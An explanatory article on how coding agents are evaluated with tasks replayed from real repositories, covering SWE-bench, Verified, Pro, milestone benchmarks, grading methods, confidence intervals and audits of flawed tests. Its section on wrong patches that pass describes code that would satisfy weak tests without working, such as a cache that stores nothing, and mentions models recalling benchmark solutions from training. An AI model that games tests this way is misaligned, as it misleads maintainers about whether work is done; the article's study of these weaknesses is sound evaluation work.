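# How coding agents evaluate their own work against real repositories, and what the results can show

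## What it means for a coding agent to evaluate itself

A coding agent is an AI system that does programming work on an existing software project. It searches the code, edits files, runs programs and reads the results, choosing each step based on what happened in the last. Self-evaluation means that the agent checks its own output and acts on the result. It can reread what it wrote, run tests, or attempt a change that a project has already made and compare its version with the one the project accepted. Researchers like the last method because software projects keep unusually full records of thousands of past problems and their solutions. But the projects kept those records for other purposes, and it is harder than it looks to tell what a comparison with them proves about an agent's competence.

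EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that in October 2026 coding agents finished, without human intervention, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. While an agent works alone, only automatic checks can stop a bad change early, and human reviewers cannot easily handle the ones that get through. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of 718 firms, found that code review took longer once firms adopted agents.

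### A date function that drops the time zone

An imaginary library for calendar programs has its code in a *repository*, which contains the project's files and the recorded history of changes to them. Each entry in that history is a *commit*, a saved version of the project with a note on who changed what.

One function in the library, `parse_date`, converts text such as `2026-03-01T09:00+02:00` into a date and time that a program can use. The `+02:00` means that local time is two hours ahead of UTC, the world's reference time. The function ignores this part, so a meeting set for 9 a.m. in Helsinki shows up at 9 a.m. in London, two hours late.

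A user reports the fault. A programmer corrects the function and opens a *pull request*, a proposal to change the repository. The set of edits in it is a *patch*. The project's maintainers, who have authority over the repository, read the patch and ask for a clearer variable name. They then merge the patch, which makes the edits part of the project.

The pull request also adds two tests. A test is a short program that runs some of the code and compares the result with an expected answer. A project's tests together are its *test suite*. One of the new tests gives `parse_date` the Helsinki text, prints the result and checks that it is again `2026-03-01T09:00+02:00`. This test fails on the old code and passes on the new. The other test gives `parse_date` a time with no zone and checks that the result is the same as before the change, to protect programs that never used time zones.

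The project's records now contain a description of the bug, the code before the fix, the fix the maintainers accepted, and tests that fail on the old code and pass on the fixed code. An agent that has never seen that fix can use the description and the old code to write its own.

### The agent is a model and a scaffold

A coding agent has a language model at its centre, which by itself only produces text. The software around the model, called the *scaffold*, supplies the instructions, carries out the edits and commands that the model requests, returns the results, and decides when to stop. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves, similarly describes an agent as a model coupled to a scaffold of prompts, memory, tools and control logic. Many engineers call the scaffold a harness, as does AI Engineer's *AI Coding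 Agents*, a guide for practitioners. It is less confusing to keep *harness* for the software that runs an agent on test tasks and grades its patches.

The scaffold can change the result a good deal. In 2024 Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton tested GPT-4 Turbo through two interfaces on the same 300 repair tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark made from the histories of real projects. The model solved 11% of the tasks using a plain command line with a worked demonstration. According to AI Engineer, it solved 18% using the team's own scaffold, SWE-agent, which displayed each file straight after an edit and rejected edits containing certain obvious errors. The model is old now, but a score still reflects the model and scaffold together, along with the tools, time and human help that the test allowed.

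### The loop

The agent receives a task, here the fault report and the old code of the calendar library. It finds `parse_date`, looks at which other functions call it, and edits it to produce a patch. The scaffold then checks the patch. It may run the test suite, prompt the model to reread the patch, or pass the patch to a second model for review. The check yields a verdict, either a pass or fail or a score. Something then has to act on the verdict, and it has four main options.

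If the agent judges its work to be good, it can submit it, but someone else usually decides whether to merge it. For example, GitHub documents an agent that prepares a draft pull request and runs tests but cannot merge its own work.

When a test fails, the scaffold usually returns the error message (expected `+02:00`, found no time zone) to the model, which edits the code again. Another edit only helps if the patch caused the failure, and sometimes it did not. AI Engineer describes PatchPilot, a system that distinguishes test runs that timed out, which may only need to be run again, from incompatibilities, which need another edit. After a set number of attempts, PatchPilot refers the problem to a person.

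An agent can also write several patches and discard most of them. Agentless, a system Xia and colleagues built in 2024, generated a batch of patches, threw out the invalid ones and ranked the rest. The idea is older than language models. GenProg, which Weimer, Nguyen, Le Goues and Forrest introduced in 2009, made trial edits to C programs, compiled the results and ran tests to decide which edits to keep.

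The remaining option is to change the agent. If its patches for date functions keep failing, a developer or the agent itself can rewrite its instructions or give it a new tool. Alternatively, someone can train the model further on the attempts that passed. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse, and changes to the model as slower but more stable. A wrong verdict on one patch wastes some of a reviewer's time or puts one bug into one project. But if a check that regularly passes incorrect work is used to change the agent in either way, it affects every patch the agent writes afterwards.

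### Three questions about an agent's work

"The agent checked its work" can refer to three rather different achievements.

The question "Is this patch correct?" is about a finished piece of code. Once someone has defined "correct", the answer is yes or no, and the evidence comes from running and reading the code.

Before it writes any code, an agent can forecast the probability that it will succeed on a task. A team could use this forecast to decide whether to give the date bug to the agent or to a colleague, or how long to let the agent run before someone checks on it. Agents tend to be overconfident in such forecasts, which limits their use for now.

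An agent's competence at a kind of work is measured as a rate over many tasks, usually the *resolve rate*, which is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes all the grading tests. An agent that resolves 60 of 100 date-handling tasks has a resolve rate of 60%, but we can't tell from that rate which of its future patches will fail. The rate is also less precise when the sample is small. Six successes in ten tasks are compatible, by a standard 95% interval, with a true rate between about 31% and 83%. Repairing a fault that a user has already described is a different job from finding a fault nobody has noticed, so a good score on one is weak evidence about the other.

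Researchers often report pass@k, which counts a task as solved if at least one of *k* attempts passes. This measures whether an agent can produce a correct patch, but not whether it can recognise one, and the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent writes five patches for `parse_date` and only one is right. The task counts as solved under pass@5, but the maintainers want one patch. If the agent cannot tell which patch is right and picks at random, it will give them a wrong one four times in five.

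Human help similarly makes results harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use agents, reports that over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention. Those successes are better evidence of what researchers and agents can do together than of what the agents could have done alone.

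### Where the verdict comes from

A verdict can come from the agent's own judgment or from an outside record.

An agent's own judgment includes most of the tests it writes for itself, as well as its opinion of its patch. Suppose the agent believes that every time zone offset begins with a plus sign. It writes code that looks for a plus sign, then tests the code on `+02:00` and `+05:30`. Both tests really run and pass, but the function still drops `-05:00`, New York's winter offset. The tests miss this error because the agent chose the inputs and expected answers under the same mistaken belief that shaped the code. AI Engineer makes the general point that running a test can be independent of the agent while the expectation behind it is not, and that adding more cases does not correct a wrong expectation.

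An outside record is evidence that other people produced for their own reasons. For the date bug, it includes the merged patch, the two tests that came with it, the reviewers' comments and any later complaint that the repair broke something. Project history is useful mainly because the agent's mistakes cannot have shaped the record if it was made before the agent tried the task.

What users do with an agent's code is also an outside record, though a noisier one. SALT-NLP's *SWE-chat* (2026) pairs transcripts of real coding sessions with the resulting commits. About 59% of agent-produced code survived into commits, and in about 46% of the analysed turns with Claude Code, users corrected or rejected the agent's work, or reported a failure. Survival is only a rough proxy for correctness, because users can discard good code after changing their minds and can keep bad code without noticing its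 faults.

Observers can mistake an outside evaluation for the agent's own. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in the early 1980s, appeared to improve itself by rewriting the rules of thumb it used to solve problems. Ren and colleagues, following a 1987 critique by Jürgen Schmidhuber, note that its practical success depended heavily on the user, who interpreted the output and pruned unproductive rules.

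A new task has no recorded solution. An agent working from a new bug report has its own judgment and the existing test suite, which did not catch the bug. On old tasks, someone can compare the agent's judgment with the known outcome many times and learn how much to trust it on new ones. This inference from old tasks to new ones can fail in several ways, even if the arithmetic is right.

### Ground truth, false accepts and false rejects

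Checks are sometimes wrong, and identifying their errors requires an independent standard of correctness, called the *ground truth*. A *false accept* is an incorrect patch that the check accepts, and a *false reject* is a correct patch that it rejects.

Four possible patches for `parse_date` show how this works. The check is the project's own two tests. The ground truth, for now, is whether a patch parses every time that has a time zone to the right moment.

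| What the patch does | Result for `09:00+02:00` | Result for `09:00-05:00` | Project's tests | Ground truth | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps any time zone | `09:00+02:00` | `09:00-05:00` | Pass | Correct | Right |
| Keeps zones with a plus sign only | `09:00+02:00` | `09:00`, no zone | Pass | Wrong | False accept |
| Converts every time to UTC | `07:00+00:00` | `14:00+00:00` | Fail | Correct | False reject |
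| Changes nothing that matters | `09:00`, no zone | `09:00`, no zone | Fail | Wrong | Right |

The plus-sign patch passes because neither test contains a minus sign. The UTC patch fails because the test compares printed text, and `07:00+00:00` differs from `09:00+02:00` even though both represent the same instant.

The test in the UTC row may have been right to fail the change. Perhaps the maintainers want the calendar to show the hour the user typed, in which case converting everything to UTC is a defect. All we know from the fault report is that meetings appeared at the wrong time, which doesn't settle the question. So the number of false rejects depends partly on whether ground truth means the fix requested in the report, what the maintainers would merge, or what keeps working a year later. The choice of ground truth can also limit which tasks are measured. When OpenAI used an AI classifier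 to judge whether agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, it counted only tasks for which it could find a ground-truth outcome. That rule is sensible, but the resulting success rates cover only checkable work, and agents may have done better or worse on the rest.

The damage from a faulty check also depends on how often the agent writes good patches. Suppose a check wrongly passes 10% of bad patches and wrongly fails 10% of good ones. If a strong agent writes 60 good patches in 100 tasks, the check passes 54 of them and 4 of the 40 bad ones, so about 7% of the accepted patches are wrong. If a weak agent writes only 10 good patches in 100 tasks, the check passes 9 of them and 9 of the 90 bad ones, so half of the accepted patches are wrong. The strong agent's score is 58%, slightly below its true rate of 60%, while the weak agent's is 18%, nearly double its true rate of 10%.

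## Turning a project's history into test tasks

To test an agent on the time zone bug, someone first has to undo the fix that the calendar library's maintainers merged. This creates a *replay task*, in which the agent starts with the repository as it was before a known change and has to make that change. The edits the project merged are the *reference patch*, often called the gold patch. Most replay tasks follow a format that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues introduced in *SWE-bench* (2023).

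### Building one task

The builder starts by choosing a change. For SWE-bench, Jimenez and colleagues took merged pull requests that resolved an *issue* (a bug report or feature request filed with the project) and edited test files. The date fix meets all three criteria. The issue describes the problem, and is usually written by someone who had not solved it, while the tests make automatic grading possible.

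A pull request contains both the solution and its tests, so the builder separates them. SWE-bench uses a script that puts edits to files with a word such as "test" in their path into the *test patch* and all other edits into the reference patch. In this example, the test patch contains the Helsinki test and the test for times without a time zone, and the reference patch contains the corrected function.

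Restoring the old code is easy because the project's records identify the pull request's base commit. The task builder also has to remove the later history, where an agent could find the fix.

Getting the old code to run is harder. It may need an old version of Python and old versions of a dozen libraries, and if one is missing, the tests fail whatever the agent does. Jimenez and colleagues found that building a separate environment for every task took too much manual work, while a single environment for each repository did not suit older versions of the code, so they used one for each release of a project. Later builders mostly use containers, which package a program with all the software it needs so that it runs the same way on any machine.

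The agent also needs a task description. SWE-bench uses the text of the issue, plus any comments posted before the first commit of the pull request. It excludes later comments, which might describe the solution.

Before using the task, the builder applies the test patch and runs the grading tests twice, first without the reference patch and then with it. The Helsinki test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, which makes it a *fail-to-pass* test. The no-zone test passes both times, so it is a *pass-to-pass* test. Fail-to-pass tests check the requested change, and pass-to-pass tests check that the agent has not broken something else. A valid task needs at least one fail-to-pass test, because if every grading test passed on the old code, an agent could succeed by doing nothing. Every grading test must also pass on the fixed code, or the maintainers' own solution would fail the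 task.

Meeting this rule shows only that the tests distinguish two particular versions of the code. The two date tests meet it, but they still pass with the patch that recognises only plus signs.

The agent sees the description and the old code, including the project's existing tests, but not the new tests. When the agent finishes, the harness adds the new tests to the agent's code and runs them. The agent resolves the task only if all the fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests pass.

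### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

Jimenez and colleagues built SWE-bench's 2,294 tasks from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. The average reference patch changes 33 lines in a codebase of 438,000, so much of the work is finding the right place to edit. Claude 2, the best model in their main test, resolved 2.0% of the tasks when a search tool chose which files it saw and 4.8% when it received the files that the reference patch had edited. The SWE-bench site now also lists a set in nine programming languages and another with issues that include images.

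Some of the original tasks were unfair. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported that one function ignored its `copy` setting and asked whether this was intentional. The hidden test checks for a deprecation warning in the exact words the maintainers agreed on while discussing the pull request, so an agent that sees only the issue has almost no chance of passing.

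To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 developers who knew Python to review 1,699 of the SWE-bench tasks. Three people rated each task from 0 to 3 for how vague the description was and for how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI dropped a task if any of them gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another serious problem. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, probably including some good ones. OpenAI then selected 500 of the remaining tasks, including as many as possible that would take a developer over an hour and choosing the rest at random.

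GPT-4o's score with the best scaffold rose from 16% on the full benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Some of the rise came from the new set's larger share of easy tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so agents had probably scored lower on the original benchmark because some of its tasks were close to impossible. A later audit in OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* found problems that the review had missed.

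Many of Verified's tasks are also small, with 161 of the 500 needing a change of only one or two lines. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) designed *SWE-Bench Pro* to be harder. They made 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, using pairs of consecutive commits that together captured how a problem was resolved, and left out changes of ten lines or fewer. The average reference patch has 107 lines across 4.1 files. Engineers built the environments by hand. An automatic process ran the tests several times on the reference solution to find inconsistent ones, and reviewers discarded tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

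SWE-bench Pro differs most from SWE-bench in its task descriptions. People rewrote each one as a problem statement with a list of requirements and, where necessary, added the names of the functions and classes that the tests would call. SWE-bench had excluded tests that call newly created functions, because an agent cannot guess their names. Supplying the names keeps those tasks in the set, but it also gives the agent part of the design. A high score on SWE-bench Pro therefore mostly reflects the ability to carry out a detailed specification, and is weaker evidence of the ability to work out what a vague report means.

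The best model in the original SWE-Bench Pro results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, resolved 43.6% of the public tasks. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 80.3%, according to CodingFleet's *AI Coding Progress Tracker*. Scores still depend on the scaffold. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports that GPT-5.4 mini scored 38.3% with a simple command-line scaffold and 50.7% with OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex CLI.

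### Making tasks from a team's own pull requests

A team can build a private set of tasks in the same way to see how an agent performs on the team's own code. Khatri (2026) did this alone in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, using 17 tasks from three repositories to test whether files such as AGENTS.md, which describe a project's conventions to agents, lead to more correct code.

Khatri kept merged pull requests that came with tests, changed several files or more than 50 lines, and needed no passwords or outside services. Each pull request's description became the prompt, and its tests became the grader. Claude Code and Codex tried the 17 tasks three times each under three conditions: with no context file, with the whole file in the prompt, and with topic pages to read on demand. Resolve rates stayed between 53% and 59% throughout, so any effect of the context files was too small to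 detect with so few tasks.

The author of a pull request usually writes its description after solving the problem, and may name the cause or the function that needs changing. Where a separate issue exists, its text makes a fairer prompt. Difficulty also matters, because tasks that pass every time or fail every time, as most of Khatri's did, cannot show whether a context file helps. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, six had mixed results for one agent only, so a set of tasks at a useful difficulty for one agent may be uninformative for another.

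An agent can do much of the work of building test tasks. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) used language-model agents to prepare environments, extract tests and write the specifications for a new benchmark. The candidate tasks still needed checking. Screening and manual review cut them from 100 to 73. An agent that builds a task has seen the solution, so the agent that attempts it should start in a fresh session, without the builder's notes.

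### Grading without running tests

If a change has no tests, a team might compare the agent's patch with the reference patch instead. Counting the characters that differ can be badly misleading. TensorZero's *Automatically Evaluating AI Coding Assistants with Each Git Commit* illustrates this with two edits. Changing `a + b * c` to `(a + b) * c` adds two characters and alters the result, whereas renaming a function and its input changes dozens of characters but does not change the behaviour.

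Engineers at TensorZero, which makes software for managing language models, compare code structure instead. Their program converts each snippet an assistant wrote into a tree of functions, variables and operations. It finds the most similar piece of the commit the programmer eventually made and counts the insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. The program adjusts the score for the size of the snippet, and a perfect match scores 1.

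The method is quick and works on every commit, but it only measures how closely a patch resembles the reference patch. An assistant that wrote one correct line of a hundred-line change could score 1, because the formula has no penalty for missing code. For the date bug, the plus-sign patch might resemble the reference patch much more closely than a correct patch that used a different library. Khatri required tests partly for this reason, and warns that grading by overlap makes results appear more variable than they are.

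A language model can also judge the patch by reading it, perhaps alongside the reference patch. It can recognise when patches that look different do the same thing, and it can comment on matters that tests rarely cover. But it only predicts what the code would do, and it can miss the same mistake the agent missed, such as a sign error. Running a test establishes what the code did, if only on one input.

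Researchers can also use the two methods to answer separate questions. *SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used tests to decide whether agents had succeeded, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare the failed work with the reference patch and sort the causes of failure into faulty logic, missing pieces and harmful extra edits. Snorkel AI (2026) likewise reports a "basic" solve rate from tests of behaviour separately from a "tasteful" one that also includes code quality.

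### A single change or a continuing history

In all the SWE-bench sets, the agent starts each task from code that the project's programmers wrote. An agent that maintains a project for months has to work with the results of its own earlier decisions. SWE-Milestone, originally called EvoClaw, tests agents under this condition.

In *EvoClaw*, Deng and Chen build tasks from *milestones*, groups of related commits that together add or change some piece of functionality. They explain that single commits are often too small to make a sensible goal, while a whole release hides the order in which its parts depend on one another. An automated process called DeepCommit groups the commits, works out which milestones depend on others, and rebuilds the code in that order to check that it runs. The benchmark has 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages, with histories of up to 750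 days. On average, a milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and about 6,200 pass-to-pass tests.

Agents work on the milestones in two ways. In the isolated version, each milestone begins from the project's correct code. In the continuous version, the agent builds on its own earlier code, and submitting one milestone unlocks those that depend on it. The harness grades a copy of the code after each submission.

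The main score gives partial credit. *Recall* is the share of fail-to-pass tests that the agent got to pass. *Precision* compares the tests it fixed with those it broke:

precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Suppose a milestone has 20 fail-to-pass tests and the agent fixes 16 of them, so recall is 0.80. If it breaks 4 existing tests, precision is 17/21, or 0.81, and the score is about 80%. If it breaks 40, precision falls to 0.30 and the score to 43%. The agent has not resolved the milestone in either case.

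Scores were above 80% on isolated milestones, but the highest score in continuous work was 38%, from Claude Opus 4.6. On scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% on isolated milestones to 21% in continuous work. The highest resolve rate in continuous work was 13%, which isn't comparable to the 80% because resolve rate gives no partial credit.

The 80% score on isolated milestones is partly a result of how Deng, Chen and colleagues prepared the tasks. They had annotators run a strong agent on the milestones, examine its failures and add missing information to the specifications. After several rounds, leading models typically scored 80% to 90%. These scores are therefore poor evidence of how agents would do with ordinary specifications. They do make the fall more convincing, because they show that agents could complete most of the same work when they started from sound code.

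These were early 2026 models, but newer ones also struggle. In FeatureArc, agents extend a single feature through two to ten stages, with no feedback on whether earlier stages passed. Across ten agents, 62.7% of first stages passed, but only 28.5% of complete features worked after the last stage. Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest, passed 83.6% of first stages and 49.3% of complete features.

Some of that fall would occur even if errors didn't carry forward. An agent with a 62.7% chance of passing each stage, regardless of what came before, would get through the average 3.6 stages only about 19% of the time. Better evidence that errors carry forward is that agents passed the new tests at 70.2% of stages that followed a success and 22.6% of stages that followed a failure. But this gap could also arise because some features are difficult throughout. SWE-Milestone avoids the ambiguity by testing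 agents on the same milestones both ways.

The two benchmarks also suggest different causes. In SWE-Milestone, agents kept adding new functions at a fairly steady rate while damage to existing ones accumulated. In FeatureArc, Wang and colleagues found that agents broke earlier behaviour in only 3.3% of the features whose new behaviour worked, and that most later failures involved a defect from an earlier stage. The newer agents may be more careful, or damage may be easier to avoid when all the work is on one feature.

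| Benchmark | One unit of work | Size of the reference change | Code the agent starts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | One pull request | 33 lines on average | The project's |
| SWE-Bench Pro | One change between two commits | 107 lines on average | The project's |
| FeatureArc | One stage of a feature | 426 source lines (median) | The agent's own, after the first stage |
| SWE-Milestone | One group of related commits | 570 lines on average | The agent's own, in continuous work |

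Models resolve a smaller share of larger tasks, even when the tasks don't form a continuing history. In *SWE-Nexus* (2026), the average resolve rate of 12 models fell from 55.2% on tasks of the smallest scope to 20.4% on medium ones and 7.4% on the largest. A resolve rate is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the tasks.

### How far chance can move a score

Suppose an agent passes 30 of 50 replay tasks. Its resolve rate is 60%, but 50 other tasks of the same kind would probably have given a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way of estimating the range of true rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate *p* on *n* tasks, its two ends are

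(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 0.6 and *n* = 50, this comes to 0.593 ± 0.131, or about 46% to 72%. With 300 passes in 500 tasks, the interval is about 56% to 64%. Ten times as many tasks make it only about three times narrower.

Many reports use a simpler formula, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that it understates uncertainty on small test sets. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the simple interval has zero width, as if the agent could never fail. The Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

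Both formulas assume that the tasks are independent, but tasks from one repository usually aren't. An agent that cannot get a project's unusual build system to work, for example, may fail every task from that project. Maintainers can learn a lot from fifty tasks about how an agent performs on their own repository, but those tasks are much weaker evidence about software in general than fifty tasks from fifty repositories.

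#### Comparing two agents

If agent A passes 30 of 50 tasks and agent B passes 38 of a different 50, B leads by 16 percentage points. By the simple formula, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +34 points, so B may not be better, and it may also have had easier tasks.

Giving both agents the same tasks removes that possibility and allows a paired comparison, which uses only the tasks where their results differ. Suppose both agents pass 29 tasks, both fail 11, A alone passes 1 and B alone passes 9. The totals are still 30 and 38. If the agents were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 1 would occur about 2% of the time, so this is fairly strong evidence for B. But the totals would be the same if both agents passed only 20 tasks, A alone passed 10 and B alone passed 18. Equally good agents would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. The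 two totals can't distinguish these cases, so a team should keep the result for each task.

#### Repeated runs

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next with nothing changed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation by running each of 12 combinations of model, scaffold and settings ten times on the 500 Verified tasks. The best and worst runs of a single combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the model's temperature to zero, which should in theory make its output repeatable, did not remove the variation. An announced improvement of two or three points could therefore come from one lucky run. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus also calculated that a reliable comparison needs about 9 runs to detect a gain of two points and 36 to detect a gain of one.

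Repeated runs also show how dependable an agent is. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, resolved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. It resolved 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. This last measure, called pass^5, matters most to someone who plans to leave an agent unsupervised.

Repeated runs can't make up for having too few tasks. For example, an agent that always passes 45% of tasks, never passes 25%, and passes the other 30% half the time has a true pass rate of 60%. One run on 50 tasks estimates that rate with a standard error of 6.9 percentage points. Unlimited runs on the same 50 tasks would reduce the error only to 5.7 points, because those tasks are still a random sample. One run on 100 tasks would reduce it to 4.9 points.

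Khatri likewise recommends adding tasks before repeats, and estimates that reliably detecting a ten-point effect would take roughly 120 to 200 tasks. In the same simulation, however, with only 17 tasks, going from three repeats to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%. Extra repeats are therefore well worth running for a team with few suitable pull requests.

### Work that history leaves out

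More tasks give a more precise estimate, but only for the kind of work that gets selected. Every replay task comes from a change that a project accepted, which leaves out rejected and abandoned pull requests, as well as the many reports that end with someone explaining that the software is working as intended. A good programmer sometimes argues against a request, but an agent that did so in a replay task would fail, because each task is based on a merged patch.

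Requiring tests excludes many more changes, including most documentation changes and most fixes to visual layout that nobody wrote a test for. Deng, Chen and colleagues note that their method cannot use projects with thin test suites or with tests that depend on outside services they cannot reach. Mistakes are often hardest to catch in these projects, so agents may do worse there than their scores on well-tested code suggest.

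A task can also depend on decisions that people made outside the repository. If the calendar library's maintainers agreed during a call that users should always see the hour they typed, the only trace in the repository may be a test that rejects conversion to UTC. A builder can recover the decision from the patch and tests and state it in the task description, as SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Milestone did. This makes the task fair, but it also tells the agent what the maintainers wanted, which the programmer who first fixed the bug had to find out.

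## When the tests give the wrong verdict

The programmer who fixed `parse_date` wrote its two tests after finishing the function. The tests were there to show that this fix worked and to catch later changes that broke it. That was enough because the maintainers also read the code and knew what they wanted from it. In a replay task, nobody reads the code, so the same tests have to accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one, including patches the programmer never imagined.

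Tests written for a single fix often give the wrong verdict on other patches for the same problem. The test writer can rely on any name or format the fix uses, so a correct patch that uses a different one may fail. The writer also has little reason to test for mistakes the fix doesn't contain, so a patch that makes those mistakes may pass.

### Correct patches that fail

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a task in which a good patch can fail the tests. Pyreverse, a tool that comes with the Python code checker pylint, draws diagrams of the classes in a program. A user reported that it ignored type hints, which give the kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this put part of the solution in a new function called `get_annotation`. The new tests import that function by name, but the issue never mentions it. An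 agent can correct the diagrams without writing a function of that name, but the test file then stops with an import error before it checks any diagrams. Jimenez and colleagues had tried to keep tests of newly created functions out of SWE-bench, but this one remained.

Another task from the same audit tests for fixes that its description doesn't mention. SymPy, a Python library for algebra, has a function called `nthroot_mod`, which finds the numbers *x* for which *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate issues with this function, and the tests cover all three. The description mentions only that the function misses the root *x* = 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues because the description left them out.

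Sometimes a patch fixes the issue but fails the test because of a single value. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) describes a Django task in which a date field crashes if someone submits an extremely large year. The issue is only about the crash, but the test requires the exact result `0-0-0`. A patch can stop the crash by returning whatever the user submitted, as the field already did for other invalid dates, but it will fail the test.

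### Wrong patches that pass

One SWE-Bench Pro task asks for a cache in Flipt, a server that switches features of other programs on and off. The cache should store results so that the server doesn't have to fetch them again, but the grading tests cover only what happens when the cache encounters an error. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that a `setJSON` function that stores nothing and a `getJSON` function that always reports finding nothing would therefore pass. Users might not notice the fault, because a server with an empty cache usually still works, only more slowly.

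Wrong patches that pass usually complete more of the task than this. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the plotting library seaborn, where the task was to make curve fitting work on data with missing values. An IBM agent's patch dropped missing values from the *x* and *y* columns separately, then raised an error if the columns' lengths differed. The patch passes the original test, in which both columns have missing values, but fails when only *x* does. *Probe to Generate* (2026) examines a Django task whose tests check the direct output of `escape()` but never run `urlize()`, which depends on it. A patch can therefore pass without making the change that `urlize()` needs.

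The harness can also misread the results of sound tests. SWE-bench's harness searches the log of a test run for test names and results. In one Django task, a log entry ran over two lines, and the harness recorded a comment, "Regression for #9362", as a test name. When Yu and colleagues corrected parsing errors like this, the recorded test lists changed for 271 of the 500 Verified tasks, and 79 patches that had counted as passes turned out to be wrong.

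### What the audits counted

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that annotators in the 2024 review that produced SWE-bench Verified flagged 61.1% of the sampled tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions. The pylint and SymPy tasks passed that screening.

In February 2026 OpenAI looked for more such flaws in 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests enforced details of one implementation, as in the pylint task. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour missing from the description, as in the SymPy task. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous problems.

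The 59.4% figure covers only the 138 tasks that OpenAI picked because a strong model, o3, kept failing them. Tests that reject correct patches make such failures more likely, so the figure can't be applied to all of Verified. If none of the other 362 tasks has such a flaw, the rate for the whole benchmark is 82 in 500, or 16%. The actual rate is probably higher, because o3 may have passed some flawed tasks by writing just what a strict test expected. Aggarwal and Hu later had two language models screen all 500 tasks, and the models flagged 23% as too strict. They flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents had resolved and 5% of those that at least 90% of the agents had resolved.

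OpenAI's selection also left out most errors of the opposite kind, where tests accept incorrect code. Weak tests make a task easier to pass, so most tasks with weak tests would have been among the 362 that nobody reviewed.

OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, partly because of the flawed tests and partly because models could recall some of the solutions from training. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had checked the descriptions, tests and earlier attempts for Pro's 731 public tasks and flagged 286 of them, which OpenAI then had reviewed in two ways. In one review, investigator agents examined each flagged task several times, running its tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or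 27.4% of the 731. In the other, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and 249 were found to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI's estimate of "~30%" is a round number between the two. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the estimate leaves out any defects the filter missed.

A model can still pass a task that is broken in this sense. The best model had passed 80.3% of the public tasks. If 30% were broken, the sound tasks could account for at most 70 points of that score, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those probably had weak tests. On others, the model must have guessed the detail that the tests required or learned it in training.

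#### The repairs in SWE-Bench Pro V2

In October 2026, Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released a revised version of Pro. They had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. To find suspect tasks, they had language models compare task descriptions with tests and examine runs in which strong agents had failed. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours reviewing the 200 tasks flagged in the last round of audits, and judged that 45 of them had been flagged wrongly.

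| Main defect | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the description leaves out | Correct patches fail | 119 | 22 |
| Description contradicts the tests | Correct patches fail | 10 | 5 |
| Grading software or environment is faulty | Correct patches fail | 228 | 19 |
| Tests miss part of the change | Wrong patches pass | 1 | 33 |
| Description gives away part of the solution or tests | Task is too easy | 18 | 4 |
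| Miscellaneous | Varies | 15 | 6 |
| **Total** | | **391** | **89** |

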